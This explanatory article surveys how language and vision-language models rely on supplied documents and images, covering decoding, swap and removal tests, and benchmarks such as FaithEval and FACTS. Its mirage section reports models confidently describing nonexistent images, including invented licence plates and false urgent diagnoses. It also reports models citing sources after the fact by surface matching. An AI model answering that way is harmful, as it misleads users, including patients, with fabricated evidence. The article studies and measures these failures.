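# Making generated text depend on the documents and images a model is given

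## What it means for generated text to rest on evidence

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. People use these models to answer questions about material they supply, such as a contract, search results, a photograph, or a medical scan. This material is the evidence, and an output is grounded when it depends on the evidence and the evidence supports it. Someone who attaches a contract to a question presumably expects a grounded answer, but models often give the answer their training makes likely, even where the attached document contradicts it.

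In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023, a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. They then asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, and LLaMA answered "Two". The researchers attributed this partly to outdated training data, since Argentina had won only two World Cups before December 2022.

### From a prompt to the next word

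Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe what happens when someone types a question into a chat window. Software first assembles a prompt from the system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) followed by the user's question, with any document pasted in as more text. It splits the prompt into tokens, replaces each token with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and passes the sequence through a neural network. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

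The network's weights, the numbers set during training, hold what the model learned and do not change while it generates text. The model uses both the weights and the document in its prompt to make each prediction, and no step of the calculation gives the document precedence.

What the network puts out directly is a score for each token, its logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that a token i with logit uᵢ gets the probability

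p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four logits would not change them.

Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so it produces the same text every time from the same prompt. That text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems instead draw each token at random according to its probability, choosing "all" 44% of the time, "the" 33%, and so on. But a real vocabulary holds so many improbable tokens that pure sampling picks them often enough to produce strange sentences. The usual remedy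 is to divide every logit by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Another remedy is to exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold such as 0.9.

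The question about Argentina involves two distributions: the model's prediction with the document, p(answer | document, question), and its prediction from the question alone, p(answer | question), which is the prior. The example below uses invented probabilities and treats the answer as a single token with three candidates.

| Answer | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 |
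| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding gives "Two". Sampling gives "Three" in four runs out of ten, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the same user would get different answers on different days. Changing the temperature doesn't help either, because it never changes the order of the candidates. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities with the document become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02.

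Yet the document has made "Three" four times as likely. The logit gap between "Two" and "Three" has shrunk from 2.08, or ln(0.80/0.10), to 0.22, or ln(0.50/0.40), and greedy decoding would switch to "Three" if the document moved the gap by slightly more than another 0.22. Researchers call a case like this, in which the evidence contradicts the prior, a knowledge conflict. A wrong answer in such a case does not mean that the evidence had no influence, since it may have moved the prediction most of the way to the answer it supports.

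### From an image to tokens

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, runs the same loop, but it must also convert pixels into a form that can be placed in a sequence with words. According to *LRCP* (2026), most current models do this with a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, one after the other.

The encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers and projects that list to an embedding, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. It then refines the embeddings with self-attention, which adds information from the other patches to each one. The projector converts the results into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 models divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096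 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each representing a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL instead uses a small network to compress each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

From there on, an image has no special status. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". Newer models may learn from mixed material from the start. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5 trained on interleaved text, image and video tokens. Its visual tokens still join the same stream as the words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the visual tokens, the text and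 the answer so far. The product still has a value without the visual tokens. For example, a question about the colour of a banana has a likely answer even without a photograph, and that answer comes from the prior, just as "Two" does for Argentina.

### Agreement with the source and agreement with the world

Faithfulness is agreement of an output with the supplied evidence, whether or not that evidence is true, while factuality is agreement with the world. The Argentina example does not show the difference, because "Three" is both faithful and factual and "Two" is neither. It would have shown the difference if Argentina had won the July 2026 final, which it lost 1-0 to Spain, as PBS News reported in *PHOTOS* (2026). "Three" would then have been false but still faithful to the old document. *HalluLens* (2025) notes more generally that text consistent with its source can be untrue when the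 relevant knowledge changes over time.

An answer can also be true without being supported by the document. Suppose the model answers "Three, the first of them on home soil". Argentina did host the 1978 tournament, but the document does not mention it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the reference text entails the negation of a claim, as the Argentina document does with "Two". The standard name for this is an intrinsic hallucination. In the second, the text entails neither the claim nor its negation. The remark about home soil is an extrinsic addition of this kind, which can be true or false. An annotator who labels by faithfulness marks the remark as an error, while one who labels by factual correctness accepts it.

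Much of the confusion comes from the word "hallucination". It once meant text without a basis in the input and then widened to cover anything factually wrong, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) uses the word for both, distinguishing factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations, whereas *HalluLens* would reserve it for inconsistency with the input or the training data. The benchmark HaluEval appears in surveys of both hallucination and factuality. A reported hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criterion the annotators applied. A tool that summarises contracts should probably not add points of law that the contract does not contain, even if they are correct, but additions of this kind may be acceptable from a general study assistant.

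### Agreement without use

Faithfulness is a relation between two texts, and a reader can check it without knowing how the model produced the output. Dependence is causal, meaning that different evidence would have led to a different output. Suppose a model is given an old document that lists only the wins of 1978 and 1986, and it answers "Two". The document supports this answer, so it would pass any competent check of faithfulness. But with a prior of 0.80 on "Two", greedy decoding gives the same answer with no document. It also gives that answer when the document lists three wins, so its agreement with the old document was luck.

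Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step supplies documents and the model cites them. They call a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affects it. This is stricter than requiring only that the statement agree with the source, and close to what grounding means. For example, a model asked for Germany's capital may take "Berlin" from a document that names the capital, or it may recall "Berlin" from training and then cite that document because it matches. The answer is the same in both cases, but Wallat and colleagues call the second post-rationalization.

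They looked for it by giving questions, each with five retrieved passages, to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from documents. They took short statements for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other passages and ran the model again. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously left uncited. The 57% measures how often the model cited a relevant passage after the statement was added to it. The paper's abstract suggests that it is the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, which the experiment did not measure.

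Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with tighter rules on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Every sentence had to carry exactly one citation, so a planted passage could be cited only in place of the original. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the pasted words, the rate is necessarily zero, because the prompt is unchanged and greedy decoding repeats the original answer.

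The fall from 57% to about 14% does not measure progress, because the models, prompts and scoring rules all differ. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers in which the old statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan reject that filter because the four words came back in 60–74% of answers even when nothing had been planted. Other groups had trained three search agents from the same Qwen model, with rewards for correct answers. These agents moved their citations about as often as the original model did, and the study would very probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points.

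A citation that follows four pasted words is poor evidence of where an answer came from, but the model may still have drawn "Heath Ledger" from the right article and attached the citation afterwards by surface matching. To find out whether the answer depends on the evidence, one has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

### Four places to intervene

A developer who wants "Three" from the Argentina document can change the prompt, the weights, the decoding or the finished output. Changing the prompt takes the least effort. An instruction such as "Answer only from the document" changes the text from which the network predicts, and adding it requires no access to the model's internals. Changing the weights requires further training on sample responses, people's preferences between responses or rewards for correct ones, so that the same prompt yields different logits. Developers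 of closed-weight models do not release the weights, so outsiders can train these models only as far as the provider allows.

Intervening in decoding changes how the software picks tokens without changing the network. Context-aware decoding, proposed by Shi and colleagues, compares the model's predictions with and without the document and favours the tokens that the document made more likely. A check on the output comes last. A checker, either a program or another model, scores how well the source supports the text, and the system discards or repairs what fails. A good checker would reject "Two" when the document lists three wins. It would pass the lucky "Two" about the old document, because it tests whether the document supports the answer, not whether the answer depended on the document.

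In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) object that principles learned in fine-tuning or stated in a system prompt are "not guaranteed to be respected at generation time", and propose optimising outputs during decoding instead. Is this more reliable than relying on learned or stated principles when the aim is text that rests on the evidence?

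## Testing whether a model uses the document or image

To compare ways of making a model rely on evidence, researchers need to measure how much it does so. They can remove the evidence, or replace it with evidence that supports a different answer, and see how the output changes. They can also compute how much the evidence changes the probabilities of the next token.

### What each test can show

The removal test repeats the question without the document or image. An unchanged answer, like "Two" in the Argentina example, does not show whether the document had any influence, because its effect may have been too weak to change the answer or it may agree with the model's prior. A changed answer is more informative, because something about the document must have caused the change, though perhaps not the sentence that contains the answer. Removal also shows how a system behaves when evidence is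 missing, for instance because a file failed to upload.

In a swap test, the tester edits the evidence so that it supports a different answer. For example, adding 1994 to the list of Argentina's wins makes "Four" the faithful answer. If the model then answers "Four", the prior is an unlikely explanation, because it gave that answer a probability of only 0.10. This is probably the best evidence of dependence that outputs alone can provide. If the model still answers "Two", it has followed its prior instead of the document. However, documents don't usually contradict what the model learned, as the edited one does, and a model that rejects a false document may still rely on a true one about an unfamiliar subject.

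Both tests miss influence that is too weak to change the answer. To capture it, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, compare the two probability distributions directly. Their prompt dependency measure is the distance between the model's prediction with the evidence, p, and its prediction without it, q, given the same question and the same answer so far. They developed it for images, but it works for documents too. Several distances would do, and they mainly use the Hellinger distance:

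H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no token has a positive probability in both.

In the Argentina example, the probabilities of "Two", "Three" and "Four" are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 with the document, and 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 without it. Their square roots differ by −0.187, 0.316 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.135, the square root of that is 0.368, and dividing by √2 gives 0.26.

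The measure can also detect influence when the document and the prior agree. Suppose the old document with two wins raises the probability of "Two" from 0.80 to 0.95 and leaves 0.03 and 0.02 for the other answers. The answer is "Two" with or without the document, but the distance is 0.17.

A high value shows that the evidence changed the model's probabilities, but not that it changed them in the right direction. The Hellinger distance is symmetric, so a document that moved the model from the first set of probabilities to the second, away from "Three", would also score 0.26. Computing the distance doesn't require a correct answer, so a developer can do it for any output. However, the calculation needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which providers of closed-weight models generally don't return, so testers of those models have to use removal and swapping instead.

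A low value on a single token does not prove that the model ignored the document or image. After the words "Argentina won the World Cup", the token "in" is likely with or without a document. If its probability is 0.96 with the document and 0.94 without, and one other token takes the rest, the distance is 0.03, although nothing is wrong with the sentence. Favero and colleagues give the example of a caption that has reached "Peanut bu", where the ending is obvious without the photograph, though the model may well have needed the photograph to start the word. Similarly, once a caption has mentioned enough objects, "kitchen" becomes likely from the text alone, because earlier words already carry the information from the image. Values are therefore more informative at tokens that introduce a fact, such as a number or the first mention of an object. They also fall, on average, as a caption gets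 longer.

### Removing the image

If someone asks about a chest X-ray and the upload fails, a grounded model should reply that it has no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models available in late 2025 did this, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image attached. The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, ranging from medical scans to circuit diagrams, paintings and handwriting.

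Every model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate numbered BYR 3342 and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 also served as the judge, and it counted a response as a mirage unless the response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A one-word answer would therefore count even if it described nothing. The rate measures how often models answer without doing either, which is still the failure that matters when an upload fails.

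The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added a type of instruction common in benchmark testing: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." A developer might write that sentence to make a model rely on the image, but it presupposes that there is one, and here it made models less likely to report that the image was missing. The models' consumer chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than their APIs, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment, with a line such as "Number of attachments: 1".

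The researchers also put a line of this kind in prompts that asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, 200 times for each of five image types. The model diagnosed diseases more often than it reported normal findings, and its most common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Software that reports an image as attached when it never arrived could therefore trigger an urgent false alarm.

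### How much accuracy survives without images

Mirages also affect the benchmarks that developers use to show that their models understand images. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro the questions from six of these benchmarks, three medical and three general, without the images. On average, the models' accuracy without images was 70–80% of their accuracy with them, and the figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

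These percentages look worse than they are, because the ratio does not subtract the accuracy that guessing would achieve. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes/no questions about radiology images, a model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep two thirds of its accuracy. The average also hides differences between models. The paper's counts of correct image-free answers, given for three of the benchmarks, imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 71–75% of its accuracy and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, only 47–55%. Even Gemini 3 Pro did better than chance, answering 32% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, correctly without the images, where guessing among five options would give 20%.

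So the text of the questions must give away some of the answers. To find out how many, the researchers took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

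The comparison is not really fair to the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 questions in the same format, and a model trained this way would be useless in a clinic. But the result shows that a model can top this benchmark without the X-rays, so a high score is no evidence that a model used them. Filtering questions in advance seems to help only partly. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, leaves out those that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the remaining questions without the images.

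Some of the clues are probably specific to each benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two benchmarks when the prompt included the benchmark's name, which suggests that the model had learned their patterns, or some of their questions, in training.

When Asadi and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-5.1's instructions saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Of the 30 subject categories in MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the announcement in 23, better with it in five, and equally well in two. The researchers infer that the model operates in two regimes and exploits hidden patterns only when it proceeds as if an image were present. That may be right, but the added sentence also asked for a reason for the chosen answer, so the announcement was not the only difference between the prompts. Whatever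 the explanation, a removal test that announces the removal will tend to underestimate how much a model can do without the evidence, and it will not detect the silent failures that occur when a file goes missing.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure that removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. Applied to three benchmarks and three models, it left 23–26% of the questions. With images restored, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The 77% of MicroVQA questions that B-Clean removed may include many that can't be answered from text but that a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would discard all of those. The questions that remain also tend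 to be the hardest. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned scores can rank the models used in the cleaning but have no meaning as absolute values.

GPT-5.1 scored 76% on MMMU-Pro with images and 48% without. This difference of 28 percentage points is hard to explain unless the images mattered, so the earlier results don't show that models ignore images when they have them. Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between scores with and without images alongside accuracy. They describe a companion study of a system for cardiac images that compared each component's answer with the answer it would have given without the image. This comparison reduced the system's rate of mirages to zero and preserved diagnostic accuracy, although the individual components still produced mirages.

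### Looking for mirages inside the model

If a model gives the same answer with and without the image, removing the image doesn't show whether the model used it when it was present. The model may have worked out the answer from the image, or it may have taken the answer from its prior. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference in the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

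They labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, objected that it could not answer. To keep the wording of questions from revealing the label, they rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs in which one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another, about the same image, did not. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the activations recorded while the model had the image.

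On pairs from three benchmarks combined, linear probes on the main stream of activations predicted the label with 72% accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, where chance was 50%. A classifier given only the response text reached 65% and 52%. The activations therefore contain some information that the text does not, but the margin is modest. Activations in the vision encoder and the projector contained no detectable information about the label, so the difference between the two kinds of response seems to arise in the language model.

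Another probe, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 92% and 77%. These results are less impressive than they sound because the researchers had also assigned the labels by comparing responses with and without the image, which gave this probe an advantage.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In "textual biases", the question alone is enough to point to an answer. In "spurious images", the model forms a false internal picture and answers from it. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions offer few clues. GPT-5-mini, used as an annotator, classified 98% of the mirage-like cases in VQA-RAD as questions a person could not answer without the image, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark.

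If the explanation were that simple, training a probe only on such questions from the latter two benchmarks should have improved it, but it did not. The researchers reply that people and models need images for different things. They measured how much the question's text raised the model's probability of the correct answer, compared with a prompt that asked only "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the question raised this probability on average in MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA and lowered it in VQA-RAD. This result fits their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis because nobody has yet altered the supposed false picture inside a model to see whether the answer changes. If they are right, removing textual clues from training data would prevent only some mirages.

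### Swapping the answer in a document

To test whether a model uses a document, a tester can put a specific answer in the document and check whether the model gives it. NQ-Swap, which Longpre and colleagues built in 2021, does this automatically. According to Shi and colleagues, it starts from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs each question with a document containing the answer. Longpre and colleagues selected questions whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or a place, and replaced that entity in the document with a random one. Responses are scored by exact match, so a response counts as faithful to the document only if it consists of the replacement entity.

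In 2023, Shi and colleagues ran both the original and the swapped versions with greedy decoding. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters scored 23.8% on the original documents and 9.6% on the swapped ones. The drop between the two scores is a better indication of how much the prior interferes than the failure rate on the swapped documents, because the model failed on most of the original documents too. Some of those failures presumably occurred because exact match rejects a correct answer with extra words around it. FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, fell from 85.5% to 73.0%, though its training had included Natural Questions. In three model families without such training, the larger of the two models tested did worse on the swapped documents than the smaller one.

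A document with a random name in it may no longer make sense, and a model could then have good reason to distrust it. FaithEval, by Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), uses documents that a language model has rewritten to read naturally. It contains 4,900 problems of three types:

- In about 1,000 counterfactual problems, the document argues at length for a false answer to a school science question. One explains that wood is magnetic, and the faithful answer to why a branch floats is then "Wood is magnetic".
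- In 2,400 unanswerable problems, the rewriting removes the information that the question asks for. A passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who car-pooled or took transit in 2015, while the question is about 2009. The correct response is "unknown".
- In 1,500 inconsistent problems, two documents disagree. One says that the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker and the other William Shakespeare. The correct response is "conflict".

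Only the counterfactual problems are strictly a swap test. The unanswerable ones are a harder removal test because they take out the answer but leave the topic, as when a search returns a relevant but incomplete page.

The builders had to make sure each document supported the intended answer and no other. A second language model checked both conditions. Three crowd workers then judged each inconsistent problem, and the majority decided whether it stayed. Human annotators agreed on over 98% of the unanswerable problems. For the counterfactual problems, the builders only checked that the document contained the words of the intended answer. In an earlier pilot study, this check had agreed almost perfectly with people's judgements.

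Every prompt included an instruction to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and those for the unanswerable and inconsistent problems also specified the response to give. A model that fails has therefore not followed an explicit instruction. Ming and colleagues count a response as correct if it mentions the expected answer, which is more lenient than exact match, so a response that named the magnetic explanation and then dismissed it could pass.

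They tested 18 models released up to September 2024. Each developer's best model scored between 30.3% and 76.8% accuracy over the three types of problem, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Whether a low score on the counterfactual problems is a defect depends on the application. A tool that reports what a contract says should repeat its terms even if they are odd, but a homework assistant should not tell a child that wood is magnetic, even if a document says so.

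### How recent frontier models score

Developers have since released much stronger models. The most comparable recent figures come from FACTS, a suite of benchmarks for factual accuracy that Google DeepMind (2025) presented in December 2025. Its Grounding benchmark gives a model a document and a request. Automated judges first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the request, so that a model cannot score by being evasive, and then accept only those that the document fully supports. The Multimodal benchmark scores answers to questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports these accuracies, in per cent, with margins of error of about 2 to 3.5 percentage points:

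| Model | Grounding (documents) | Multimodal (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 40.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro did worse with documents than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored higher on a separate benchmark of knowledge recalled from training, with 76.4% against 63.2%. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were nearly equal on that knowledge benchmark, at 57.1% and 55.8%, but GPT-5 scored almost twice as high on Grounding. Better recall of training knowledge evidently does not make a model keep to a document. It may even lower the score on a test like Grounding, which penalises true statements that are not in the document.

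The image scores are lower, but they are not directly comparable with the document scores. Identifying the species of an insect in a photograph requires knowledge of insects as well as the photograph, so a wrong answer does not show that the model ignored the photograph. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, reported in March 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Pro still led the 21 models on the Multimodal benchmark, with a score of 46.86%.

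Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, but the change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro shows that a newer model does not necessarily follow documents more closely. FACTS measures whether the document supports an answer, not whether the answer depends on it, so an answer that matches the document by luck can pass.

Anyone choosing a model can test its dependence on documents using their own material. The tester needs a set of questions, the document for each one, and a copy of each document edited to support a different answer. The tester runs every question with the original, with the edited copy and with no document, using the finished system's prompt and without mentioning the edits. The share of answers that follow the edit measures dependence on the document, and the share of confident answers with no document shows how often the system will answer confidently when retrieval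 fails. With 200 questions, each share has a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish models as far apart as o3 and GPT-5 were on Grounding.

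## Why models answer without the evidence

Removing or editing the evidence shows whether a model depends on it, but not why a model doesn't. The remedy depends on the reason. A model that never learned what to do when an image is missing needs a different fix from one that processed the document correctly and then answered from memory.

### Training barely penalises ignoring the image

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) work out how much a model can lower this loss by using the image.

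Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The best possible model that uses the image predicts p(A | Q, V). Its average loss is the entropy H(A | Q, V), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the question and the image are both known. The best model that ignores the image predicts p(A | Q), and its average loss is H(A | Q). According to their Proposition 1, the gap between the two is

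H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the image, given the question. It measures how much information about the answer the image adds to the question, which is exactly how much a model loses by ignoring the image.

Suppose the answer to a certain kind of yes/no question is "yes" 90% of the time. A model that ignores the image does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its loss in bits is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 when the answer is "yes" and log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 when it is "no", for an average of 0.47. Reading the image perfectly would lower this average to zero, a reduction of 0.47 bits per question. If "yes" were correct 99% of the time, the reduction would be only 0.08 bits.

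The proposition compares the best possible model of each kind, given unlimited data from the training distribution, so it does not predict what a real training run will produce. The model that uses the image still has the lower loss unless the image adds nothing. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize that training might nevertheless end up near the model that ignores the image because the language model has already learned to predict many answers from text, which leaves little error for the vision components to learn from.

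The gap also varies by subject. Across the ten domains tested, from chest X-rays to video frames, images added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy. The same algebra would apply to documents. If most of the documents supplied in training match what the model has already learned, using them also reduces the loss only slightly, but the experiments all concern images.

Proposition 2 is about inputs that training leaves out. If every training question comes with the right image, the loss does not depend on what the model would answer when the image is missing, blank or wrong. A model that declines in those cases and one that invents an answer can have the same training loss. To predict which of these will happen, Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model averages over the images its training data make likely for the question:

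p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

If one kind of image dominates the sum, the model answers as though it had received an image of that kind. Medical images are often collected because they show something noteworthy, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal findings when the scan was missing.

The averaging is an unproven assumption. It is also hard to test from outputs, because averaging over all likely images gives the prior, p(answer | question). A model that fills in an imaginary scan may therefore behave identically to one that repeats the usual answer. The premise that training contains no missing or mismatched images will also not hold for every model, since there are public datasets with unanswerable visual questions.

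An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues supports the general idea. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions paired only with their correct images. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but the rate at which it treated a blank or wrong image as the right one rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Part of this increase may be due to the format of the answers. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised the rate to 89.9%, so training on short answers may have removed the model's tendency to object. Larger models do better but still make this mistake. On a separate test, the rate was 45.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter one.

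A practitioner can check whether a model is answering from the question alone by asking it the same question about a blank image and about many images with different correct answers. If the answers hardly vary and match the usual answer to that kind of question, the model is probably not using the images.

### The image's influence fades as the text grows

A language model uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens. At each step it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. As *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out, the share that goes to a fixed set of image tokens therefore tends to shrink as text accumulates, unless the model increasingly favors the image. If all weights were equal, 256 image tokens in a sequence of 300 would receive 85% of the attention, but only 20% after another 1,000 tokens of text.

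Favero and colleagues found a matching pattern in photo captions written by LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. Near the start of a caption, LLaVA mentioned almost no objects that were absent from the photo, but such objects became more frequent as the photo's influence on the next token fell.

This is a correlation, and fading is not the only possible explanation. Captions tend to name the obvious objects first, so the later ones may be harder to recognise.

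Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself causes hallucinations. They used LLaVA and two other early models on 500 photographs, and measured the position of each invented object as a fraction of the caption's length. Invented objects appeared earlier when they cropped the photographs to about a third of their area. They also appeared earlier when the researchers added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details.

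Fading could account for that result, because the added description also puts more text between the image and the caption. But cropping adds no text. It leaves fewer objects to describe, and the models seem to have run out of recognisable objects sooner and continued with plausible ones. Invented objects also tended to recur across different prompts for the same photograph, which suggests that the scene itself makes certain objects likely.

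In *ReMAP*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how the influence of images fades as a model reasons. They had an adapted version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason about a question, then ran it over the same reasoning text with the images scrambled and recorded how often the most probable next token changed. It changed at 11.73% of positions in the first eighth of the reasoning and at 2.25% in the last eighth. With blank images, the rate fell from 14.82% to 2.50%.

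So the image does influence later tokens less. But by then the text already contained what the model had taken from the image, so the test doesn't show whether the model is failing to use the image or no longer needs it.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, show that a model can stop needing the image partway through its response. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count the objects of a given colour step by step, and blocked its attention to the image from different points in the response. Blocking it from the start reduced accuracy. Blocking it after 32 tokens reduced accuracy about two thirds as much, and after 64 tokens the loss was small. When the prompt listed the colours of all the objects, blocking did not reduce overall accuracy at any point they measured, but when the list left out the colours, it still did. Fading attention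 to the image therefore does harm only when the model still needs something from the image that it has not yet put into words.

Attention weights are not a reliable way to detect hallucination. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the 30% of tokens with the least attention to the image are more often hallucinated than the rest. Yet *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that total attention to the image was not significantly lower in the hallucinated ones. Later in a caption, attention to the image falls and invented objects become more common, so position alone could produce an association between low attention and hallucination.

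### Long reasoning can override the image

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, which puts much more text between the image and the answer. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three such models at various points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose over the first steps and then levelled off, but on MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak.

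The researchers had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. GPT-5 attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. Inserting the image again at four points in the reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5% compared with ordinary reasoning. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's access to the image, but the gain is small.

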